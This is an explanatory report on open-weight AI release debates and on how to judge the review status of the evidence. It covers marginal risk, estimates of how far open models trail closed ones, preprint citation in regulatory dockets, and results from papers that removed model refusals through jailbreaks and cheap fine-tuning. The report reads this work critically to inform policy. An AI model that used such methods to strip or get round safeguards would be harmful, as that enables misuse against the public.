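# How unreviewed technical AI safety claims enter policy debates about open model release

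## Open model weights and the dispute over releasing them

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT produces its answers by using billions of numbers, called weights, to perform calculations on a user's text. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program works through an enormous body of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The weights determine what information the model can supply and how it behaves, including whether it declines to write a threatening letter.

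Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the models only through a website or a paid API. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify them. Meta's Llama series made this practice famous, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI now follow it. "Open" refers only to the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open even when its developer keeps the training data and code private and forbids some uses in the licence.

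Governments have argued since 2023 about whether to let developers release model weights openly. Much of the technical evidence has reached them as preprints (papers posted before, or without, independent expert review), companies' reports on their own or their rivals' models, and tests with unpublished details. To judge this evidence, readers need to know some technical terms and roughly what each party wants.

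### What release changes

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. When a model is closed and runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also add safeguards outside the weights, such as filtering conversations, having staff watch for abuse, and banning users.

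A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks can work on both closed and open models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as when a firm teaches a model its product catalogue or a university adds a language that the original training neglected. But fine-tuning can also erode a model's training to refuse. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same problem arises there, though a closed developer can stop selling the service.

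Once a model's weights are public, anyone can modify the model, including its refusals. People who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. The download does not include the safeguards that surround a closed model.

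The developer also loses the ability to see how people use the model, because a copy on a private machine sends nothing back. This privacy might appeal to a hospital with confidential records, but it also keeps the developer from noticing when someone uses a copy for fraud. Companies that host open models for paying customers, however, know which models they run, so Kapoor and colleagues see some room for monitoring there.

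A release also cannot be undone. The developer can remove the files from a website, but not the copies other people have downloaded. In its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which distributed one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

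Governments have three broad choices, and they can mix them. Restriction means forbidding or delaying some releases, or limiting who may receive the weights. The argument for it starts from the fact that open release is irreversible, so a developer can't correct a mistake as it could with a closed model. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than their victims. A ransomware gang changes tactics in a week, for example, while a hospital needs longer. Export controls are another form of restriction, but Khawam (2026) thinks, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that they work only at certain chokepoints once the weights are out.

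Support for a general ban on open-weight models is easy to overstate. By July 2026, a ban was being discussed widely enough in the United States that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic, a closed developer that often warns about misuse, says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (company statement, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In that statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

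Monitoring means testing models as they appear, finding out who uses them, and keeping restriction as an option. It appeals to people who find the evidence too weak to justify a ban but too worrying to ignore. One drawback, which NTIA acknowledged, is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify stopping a release may arrive only after the release.

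Promotion means helping developers publish more, through money, computing power, government purchases or legal protection. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes the fullest industry case for it. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and let outsiders find flaws that a closed developer might miss or hide. They concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but respond that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

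A second argument for promotion is that if American developers withdrew, the world would download Chinese models instead, and these might be less safe. Hedlin (2026) makes this argument in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* and proposes that Washington commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open models that meet safety and performance criteria. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called for building an American alternative and tracking which Chinese models are running in the country.

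Beijing's position on open weights is less settled than Chinese companies' releases suggest. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping endorsed openness and asked for "security and controllability" in the same July 2026 speech.

Nearly everyone who speaks in this dispute has a financial stake in it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out the computers, and Anthropic competes with models that are free to download. These interests are a reason to ask all of them the same questions about their evidence, though they don't make that evidence wrong.

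### Three claims that debates run together

A witness who calls an open-weight model dangerous may mean any of three things:

- People can remove the model's safeguards. The usual evidence is an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when testers attack its safeguards.
- The model is capable of harm. Here the evidence has to show what the model, or a person using it, can actually accomplish.
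- Release adds to the harm already possible. Only a comparison can support this, between what people can do with the released model and what they could do anyway.

Evidence that a model's refusals can be removed does not show that the model is dangerous. If it is too weak to find a flaw in a company's software, removing its refusals will not change that. Even a capable model may add little risk if many people have already downloaded an equally capable one. People who favour release make a similar mistake in the other direction when they point out that some dangerous fact is already on the internet. This addresses the worry about the fact, but not the worry that a model could do skilled work for someone who lacks the skill.

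*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a Moonshot AI model days before its open release. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body. The testers found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber tasks, so anyone who downloaded the weights would have little to remove. They also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, though, and its builders had included a route for the attacker.

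The document contains evidence relevant to the third claim but does not settle it. Four closed models had already completed the same exercise, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten, which suggests that K3 added little. But the testers had switched off safeguards on the US closed models, which an ordinary customer cannot do. K3 also went further than the best earlier open model the testers compared it with, which averaged step 11. How much the release added therefore depends on how well the closed models' safeguards hold up against real attackers, which this assessment did not measure.

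### Marginal risk, step by step

This third quantity is called marginal risk, the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models, the internet and already released models make possible. Kapoor and colleagues gave the idea its most influential form in a position paper in February 2024. Most of them work at universities, and some work at organisations that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted a method from computer security into six steps. An ordinary fraud illustrates the steps, in which a finance clerk receives an email, apparently from the boss, asking for urgent payment of an invoice.

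1. Identify the threat, including who carries it out and with what resources. Here it is a lone fraudster with a laptop. A foreign intelligence service would need its own analysis.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters have written such emails by hand for decades, and some clerks pay.
3. List the existing defences. Mail filters catch many of these messages, and a sensible office makes the clerk telephone before paying.
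4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The filters work on scam emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, so smoother prose may add little. Quantity might add more, if a model can tailor thousands of messages overnight. The analyst would want figures on how many get through, and would also check whether closed models write the same emails when asked.
5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. Mail companies can retrain their filters, perhaps with the help of open models.
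6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance that filters will keep improving as fast as the scams do.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They cautioned that an incomplete study may be right in everything it reports, but does not by itself show that open models increase the risk to society.

The framework did not clear open models in general either. The paper applies it to two cases and reaches opposite conclusions. The marginal risk looked low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But it looked considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing programs had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people without any skill make them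 of a specific person on a laptop or even a phone. Victims had already come forward, and the plausible defences were weak.

An assessment of marginal risk holds only for the models and defences of its date. The paper's first verdict explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it looks shakier now that an open-weight model can, once in ten tries, take over a small simulated network by itself. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert publicly asked whether he had misjudged the cyber risks of open models (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

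The method also has limits, two of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot weigh added risk against added benefit, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and it covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. The choice of baseline creates another problem. If each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last one released, a series of small increases, each defensible on its own, can add up to a large increase in risk. NTIA, which adopted the marginal test, warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

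### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline includes what closed models can already do, and defenders with access to those models can use the time before open models catch up. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Many people have since repeated the figure, usually without describing the method behind it.

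The institute gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the closest results, and counted the months between their release dates. The larger test had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with no security training to ones that require ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The other test used simulated networks, including The Last Ones, with ten runs per model. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The figures of four and seven months therefore come from different kinds of test.

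The headline range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. This implies a lag of more than seven months. However, UK AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months, so by its own measure the gap has narrowed. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. But the closed models it matched them with all date from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute has recorded. It does not predict when open models will make similar jumps.

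Estimates of the lag vary with the measure used. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind by October 2026. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different general index and found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The 29-day increase reflects only the passage of time, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. A figure for the gap therefore means little without the test and date behind it.

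### From the LLaMA leak to late 2026

The open models that first worried legislators were mostly American, but most of the leading ones are now Chinese. A US rule that bound only US developers would not apply to the Chinese models.

- March 2023: the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, leak online.
- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2 for general download.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that requires a federal report on the risks and benefits of open weights.
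- July 2024: NTIA publishes that report. In the same month Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B, which by Raschka's measure is 71 days behind the closed frontier.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a capable reasoning model. Observers begin to speculate, as Webster recalls, that Beijing will eventually force its developers to close their models.
- November 2025: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI rates it the most capable Chinese model to date and sees a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier.
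- June 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, "probably" the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release in the view of CAISI, though well behind the strongest closed US models.
- July 2026: UK AISI publishes its estimate of the gap, Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, and the industry letter against restrictions appears.
- September 2026: Anthropic's researchers object that Z.ai has released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*).
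- December 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on Raschka's comparison. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, leads the American ones, about three months behind Kimi.

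## Finding out how far a claim has been reviewed

The leading open-weight models now change every few months, and academic review often takes longer. Anyone telling a legislature about this year's models therefore has to rely partly on work that no independent expert has formally assessed. Such work may well be right, but knowing who had a chance to catch its mistakes helps readers judge how much checking is left.

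### Who checks before publication

A preprint gets the least checking. Its authors may have asked colleagues for comments, but nobody has to approve the science. Moderators at arXiv, the website where most AI preprints appear, check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but not whether it is correct. Anyone can download a preprint for free, though, and a surprising one may attract more expert criticism in its first week than a dull conference paper ever gets.

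A conference or journal sends each paper to a few outside experts and accepts or rejects it based largely on their reports. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the big conferences are as selective as good journals. Conferences also host workshops, which usually review papers more lightly, so a footnote that gives only the conference's name may refer to a workshop paper.

For a company report, the company's own staff design the test, run it and decide what to publish. Some companies bring in outside help, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, and as Anthropic did for the Claude 3 model card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model). The same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in both, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). But a contractor who helps run a test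 has not reviewed it. Peppin and colleagues also found that Anthropic had not fully reported its methods.

A security vendor's test also involves a conflict of interest, because the vendor sells protection against the problem it is measuring. The test may be sound, but the vendor picks the models and the prompts, and a finding of no problems would give customers less reason to buy its software.

Think tanks often have their own review process. RAND, a large American research institute, sends draft reports to reviewers it selects from inside or outside the institute. These reviewers can be stricter than conference reviewers, but RAND decides whether the authors have answered their criticisms.

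Government testers have access that most academics lack. For example, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 to closed models running without their safeguards. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison, so the main checking happens inside the agencies.

An unpublished demonstration may go unchecked. Suppose a campaigner visits a senator's office, types a question into a laptop and gets an alarming answer. The senator's staff have seen one run and do not know how many earlier runs failed, whether the answer was correct, or whether a search engine would have given it too.

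Classified briefings can draw on better evidence than anything public, and officials with a security clearance may question the analysts closely. Everyone else has only the word of the person who describes the briefing, such as a legislator who says "I have seen the intelligence."

### What peer reviewers do

Reviewers read the paper and ask whether the method suits the question, whether the authors know the earlier work and whether the conclusions go further than the results. They seldom repeat an experiment or examine the raw data, and they largely trust that the authors ran the tests they describe. Their job ends when the conference accepts the paper, so they don't revise their verdict when a stronger model comes out.

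What reviewers judge depends on the type of paper. Kapoor and colleagues published their framework for marginal risk in July 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, with the word *Position* added to the start of the paper's title (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). ICML accepts position papers for the quality of their arguments, and a reviewer can recommend one without agreeing with it. According to the paper's project page, the organisers also picked it for a talk, which few accepted papers receive. An advocate of open release can therefore call the framework peer-reviewed, but the reviewers did not certify that open models are safe, and the paper does not claim that they are.

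Reviewed papers also build on unreviewed ones. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) wrote *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, a survey of 167 papers about the harms of AI, for FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their database search turned up many preprints, some of them heavily cited, and they told readers to interpret the findings of such papers with caution. FAccT's reviewers assessed the survey, but they could hardly have assessed every preprint in it. A committee report that cites the survey as peer-reviewed is likely to leave out the caution about preprints.

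### Why the research circulates first

In February 2024, NTIA asked the public more than 50 questions about the benefits and risks of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues posted their preprint a week later. The ICML version appeared in July, the same month as NTIA's report. NTIA could hardly have used the paper if it had first appeared at ICML.

Computer scientists also often post papers before peer review, and few think less of a colleague for it. These papers are free to read, which matters to a charity or a legislator's office without a journal subscription. A model can also go out of date while a paper about it is under review. The published version of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* came out in June 2025, but its evidence on language models consisted of four studies from 2023 and 2024. One of them tested Google's Bard, a name Google had dropped by the time the paper was published.

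### How many preprints reach regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unreviewed research reaches American regulators through public comments. When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can write in, and the agency collects the replies in a public file called a docket. The researchers chose 40 dockets on AI from ten agencies. Each docket had led to an official response, such as a report. They dropped comments under two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the citations and bibliographic databases to work out whether each research paper had passed peer review by the day the commenter cited it.

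Preprints made up 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research articles. Companies, universities and campaigners all often cited them, though the raw share ranged from 26.4% among trade associations to 51.0% among civil society organisations. The differences between types of commenter were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisation.

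The commenters cited 921 different preprints, and 401 of these (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The others did not necessarily fail review, since many are recent and some authors never submit their papers anywhere. Tran and colleagues quote an older estimate that up to 66% of computer science preprints are eventually published.

The figure most likely to turn up in speeches is that 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research went to preprints, compared with 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities. But businesses' own preprints made up only about a tenth of their research citations in this part of the analysis. Businesses cited research 748 times, including 117 citations to their own work, of which 75 were to preprints. With so few cases, the 64.1% is also imprecise, and the researchers give a range of 55% to 72%. They present the pattern as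 something for others to study further.

Only about a fifth of the commenters' 26,540 citations were to research articles of any kind. More than half were to websites, a category that ranges from news stories to company blogs. Most of the cited material is therefore outside the scope of a debate about preprints and journals.

The study has other limits. The team rechecked 180 papers by hand and found that the recorded publication status was right for 169, so roughly one in sixteen may be wrong. They did not record whether commenters cited a preprint to support or attack it, and they could not tell whether the citations influenced any regulator. The dockets cover AI in general, so the share could differ for comments on open weights.

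The study is also a preprint itself, and parts of it look unreviewed. The appendix has a leftover template line with dates from 2007 and 2009. The text describes 40 dockets, but one of the statistical tables lists 26. According to the discussion, businesses cite their own research most often, but in the paper's figures, 40.3% of the research universities cite is their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. A reviewer would probably have caught that contradiction. The main percentages don't depend on the mistaken claim, and the paper includes the counts behind them, so a reader can redo the arithmetic.

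### Tracing a source's history

The first step is to find the original source, even when a respectable paper has already summarised it. Tran and colleagues say their 41.9% closely matches an earlier finding that preprint citations in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The earlier study, a 2025 preprint, looked at academic papers containing the words "AI" and "policy", not at policy documents, and counted how many cited at least one preprint. A paper with sixty references to journals and one to a preprint counts the same as one that cites only preprints. The rise is real, but it happened among academics, and the 40% and the 41.9% measure different things.

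Counting citations in policy documents requires a different kind of database. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) searched an index of policy documents from around the world for citations to more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019. They found that 3.9% had been cited at least once, usually after a delay. The study was not designed to measure preprints, so it is not a reliable source for their share either.

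The next step is to compare the date of the original with the date of the citation. Anyone who cited Kapoor and colleagues in a comment to NTIA in March 2024 was citing a preprint, even though a bibliography compiled today would give the ICML version. Dates also show which models the evidence can cover. If a witness in late 2026 cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* as evidence about "current" models, that evidence is about GPT-4 and Claude 3.

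The next step is to compare versions. arXiv keeps every version of a preprint and shows the date of each, but people usually cite the date of the first. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) was posted in October 2023, yet its abstract now reports a result for Mixtral, which Mistral AI released that December. That result must have been added later, so someone who cited the paper in November 2023 cannot have been relying on it.

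Sometimes a paper changes little between versions. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported in *BadLlama* that they had cheaply removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. They posted the paper on 31 October 2023 and revised it the following March and May. All three versions have the same file size, to the kilobyte, so the revisions were probably small. Kapoor and colleagues changed a few words of their abstract between the preprint and the ICML version and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 as an example, but kept the conclusion.

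Readers can check for later publication by searching the conference's proceedings or a bibliographic index by title and by author, because titles change. The arXiv record for *BadLlama* gives no journal or conference, and in 2024 dblp, an index of computer science publications, listed it only as a preprint. This does not show that anyone rejected the paper, as Gade and colleagues may have moved on to the next model.

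The remaining checks are about money and access. A paper's first page usually gives the authors' employers, and the acknowledgements often name the sponsors. Authors may be more open in blog posts. In *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), a post from earlier that October, three of the *BadLlama* authors thank Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about dangerous AI, and describe their work as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights". The other side has interests too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has 13 authors, four of whom work for Cohere or Mistral AI, which both release open-weight models and would lose from strict rules.

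Gade and colleagues withheld their altered model, training data and method in case someone misused them. That was a reasonable precaution, but outsiders cannot verify the exact scores without them. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and nobody outside the company can then repeat tests of those versions, whereas a published Llama 2 file will still run in ten years.

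The table applies these checks to six works cited in the dispute. The three not already discussed are a 2023 preprint by Soice and colleagues, who had students without scientific training ask language models about planning a biological attack; a 2024 RAND report on a similar exercise; and OpenAI's test of GPT-4. Most details of these three come from Peppin and colleagues.

| Work | Type and first date | Review | Who did it or supported it | What outsiders can check |
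|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues | Preprint, October 2023 | None listed | Staff of Palisade Research and Conjecture; the Center for AI Safety gave computing power | The description of the tests; the authors keep the model, data and method private |
| *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues | Position paper, February 2024 | ICML, July 2024 | 25 authors, mostly at universities and non-profits, some at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI | The whole argument; there is no experiment |
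| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues | Literature review, December 2024 | FAccT, June 2025 | 13 authors, four of them at Cohere or Mistral AI | The studies it reviews, where these give enough detail |
| Soice and colleagues | Preprint, June 2023 | None when posted | A group around the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt | The design; most of the models are closed |
| RAND report | Think-tank report, 2024 | RAND's own | RAND, with Gryphon Scientific | The design and scores; the models have no names in the review's summary |
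| OpenAI test | Company report, 2024 | OpenAI's own | OpenAI on its own model, with Gryphon Scientific | The design and results; OpenAI keeps the weights |

Three of these works overlap, though they would look like independent support for one another in a footnote. Gryphon Scientific took part in both the RAND and the OpenAI studies, which are two of the four studies that *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, relies on for language models. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the marginal risk paper, also co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. A legislator who hears that "several papers agree" should ask how many separate groups produced them.

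### When review status misleads

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* passed review with an error that a careful reader can find in a minute. The caption of its main table says that every study comparing a language model with the internet found a "non-significant" increase in risk. The table lists three such studies. For RAND and OpenAI, it reports no statistically significant uplift, meaning improvement in what people could do with the model's help. But for Anthropic's Claude 3, it reports "minor uplift" of unclear statistical significance. Someone who copied the caption into a briefing would be claiming a non-significant result for three studies when the table supports that claim for only two.

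The preprint that Peppin and colleagues posted in December 2024 has the same caption, so review didn't correct the mistake. The conclusion also stayed the same, but the published version improved in other respects. It explains why the authors considered only two ways in which AI might add to biological risk, and it calls for more involvement by specialists in biology and risk management.

*BadLlama* has no recorded review and an openly political purpose, but its central point, that users can remove a model's safeguards with further training, was right. Two other groups posted preprints in the same month reporting that further training could undo the refusals of Llama 2 models. Kapoor and colleagues, who are much friendlier to open release, accept the point, and UK AISI treated it as established in 2026. A staff member can safely repeat it in this general form.

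The price is less certain. Gade and colleagues say the job cost less than $200, and so do Lermen and colleagues, but all three people who wrote the second paper also worked on the first, so both estimates come from the same team.

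## Reading a result about jailbreaks or removed safeguards

The evidence that a model's refusals are easy to defeat goes back to a few preprints from the second half of 2023, including the two Llama 2 papers that give the same $200 price. NTIA's report on open weights cited the first of those two, by Gade and colleagues. Every model in the preprints is now obsolete, but newer tests report the same kind of percentage and often have the same weaknesses.

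### Five experiments from 2023

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that software could produce jailbreaks automatically. They developed the attacks on small open models and then tried them on closed ones. GPT-3.5 answered 86.6% of 388 harmful requests, while Claude 2 answered 2.1%. Supporters of open release can cite the paper to show that closed models fail too, while opponents can point out that the researchers used open models to develop the attacks.

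The paper gives three different figures for GPT-4. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, the overview of results gives 53.6% for GPT-4, and the table of results gives 46.9%. The table's figure is the safest to quote because the table also defines the counting rule, which treats a request as answered if any of several attacks worked. The best single attack on GPT-4 succeeded 34.5% of the time.

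The other four papers used fine-tuning. Gade and colleagues retrained the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and Lermen and colleagues retrained the largest version, with 70 billion weights, on a single graphics chip. Retraining can damage a model's general abilities, so both teams also ran ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the scores hardly changed. Lermen and colleagues later gave a talk on their paper at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, so it has probably had at least a light review.

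Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, broke GPT-3.5's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service with only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, though to a lesser extent. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the test requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A school that fine-tunes a model to help with homework could therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident.

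In November 2023, Zhan, Fang and colleagues removed the refusals of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by fine-tuning it on 340 examples (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*). They put the cost at under $245, but this was partly a guess because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. The researchers were testing it in collaboration with OpenAI, and they estimated a price from what the company charged for GPT-3.5.

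The table gives each paper's main result. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Work | Model | Requests | Share answered, before and after | What counted as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 388 | 8.0%, 46.9% | A "reasonable attempt" to comply, under any of several attacks |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 520 | 1.0%, 97.9% | No stock refusal phrase |
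| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | 783 | 5.0%, 99.4% | No refusal found by software or, for the modified model, by a human reader |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 330 | 1.8%, 88.8% | The top score for harmfulness, with GPT-4 as the grader |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 330 | 0.3%, 50.0% | The same |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 59 | 6.8%, 94.9% | A wholly or partly harmful answer, in the judgement of one of the authors |

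These papers show that fine-tuning is a problem for closed models as well as open ones, since ten examples did more damage to GPT-3.5 than to Llama 2. In February 2025, *Illusory Safety*, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reported the same weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a closed developer can still respond. After hearing from Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI began to filter some harmful requests out of its fine-tuning service, although the researchers' own training examples still got through.

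Even a summary by specialists can overstate these numbers. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) on Qi and colleagues' work states that ten examples caused both models to respond to "most harmful prompts". That is true of GPT-3.5, but Llama 2 responded to exactly half.

The old argument about whether removing a model's refusals cost $200 matters much less now, because the price has dropped sharply. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing them from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the smaller version in five minutes for less than $0.50. Only one person has to do this, since others can download the modified model.

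### Safeguards meant to survive modification

In a 2023 paper, Lermen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no technique that provably removes a dangerous ability from a language model without ruining the model. Researchers have since looked for safeguards that are at least harder to remove.

Filtering the training data is one of the more promising safeguards for open models. If a model never learns the dangerous facts, an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data that excluded text on topics related to biological weapons. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards did, and lost no ability in unrelated subjects. But they could still use the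 missing facts when the prompt included them, so filtering protects less once a model can search the web.

These were small models by the standards of 2026, and filtering suits facts better than skills. Lermen and colleagues had already pointed out that it does not deal with abilities that have both good and bad uses. For example, a developer who wants a model to repair insecure software cannot easily filter out the knowledge of what makes software insecure.

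Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would fail, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested the modified model. According to the company's paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

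This kind of test is much more useful to a legislator than a refusal rate, because it measures the capability that remains without the safeguards. But "worst case" overstates what it shows, because OpenAI chose the tests and the threshold, and somebody else may later find a better way to train the same weights. The comparison with o3 also needs care, because OpenAI could watch for misuse of o3 and ban the user, which it can't do when people run open weights themselves.

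FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of different sizes and found more dangerous capability in the larger ones. Refusal rates would not show this difference, because they can be near zero at every size once the safeguards are gone.

Claims that a model's safeguards are "robust" also need checking, because the word may refer only to jailbreaks. In July 2026, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. According to the summary from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the tests covered only prompts, and people who run their own copy of the model can get around the safeguards anyway.

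Resistance to direct requests is even weaker evidence. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly, but between 98% and 100% of low-skill attacks succeeded in each area tested. People could truthfully cite this test to say that the model refused everything or that it refused almost nothing, depending on whether they support or oppose it.

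### What to ask of an attack success rate

The list of requests largely determines what the percentage means. Four of the five 2023 papers took some or all of their requests from AdvBench, a list that Zou and colleagues wrote for their own study. Gade and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 requests were slight variations on one question, and that the list included little about large-scale harms such as biological weapons. Lists can also include requests that hardly anyone would call dangerous. In the test by Zhan and colleagues, the original GPT-4 answered four of the 59 requests, one of which was for tax advice.

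The number of requests limits how precise the result can be. Zhan and colleagues' 94.9% is 56 answers out of 59, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99%. Near-duplicate requests reduce the precision further, because a model that answers one version of a question will probably answer the next. Zhan and colleagues also drew their test requests from the same pool as their training examples. The modified model at first answered ten of the 16 harder requests that they wrote separately.

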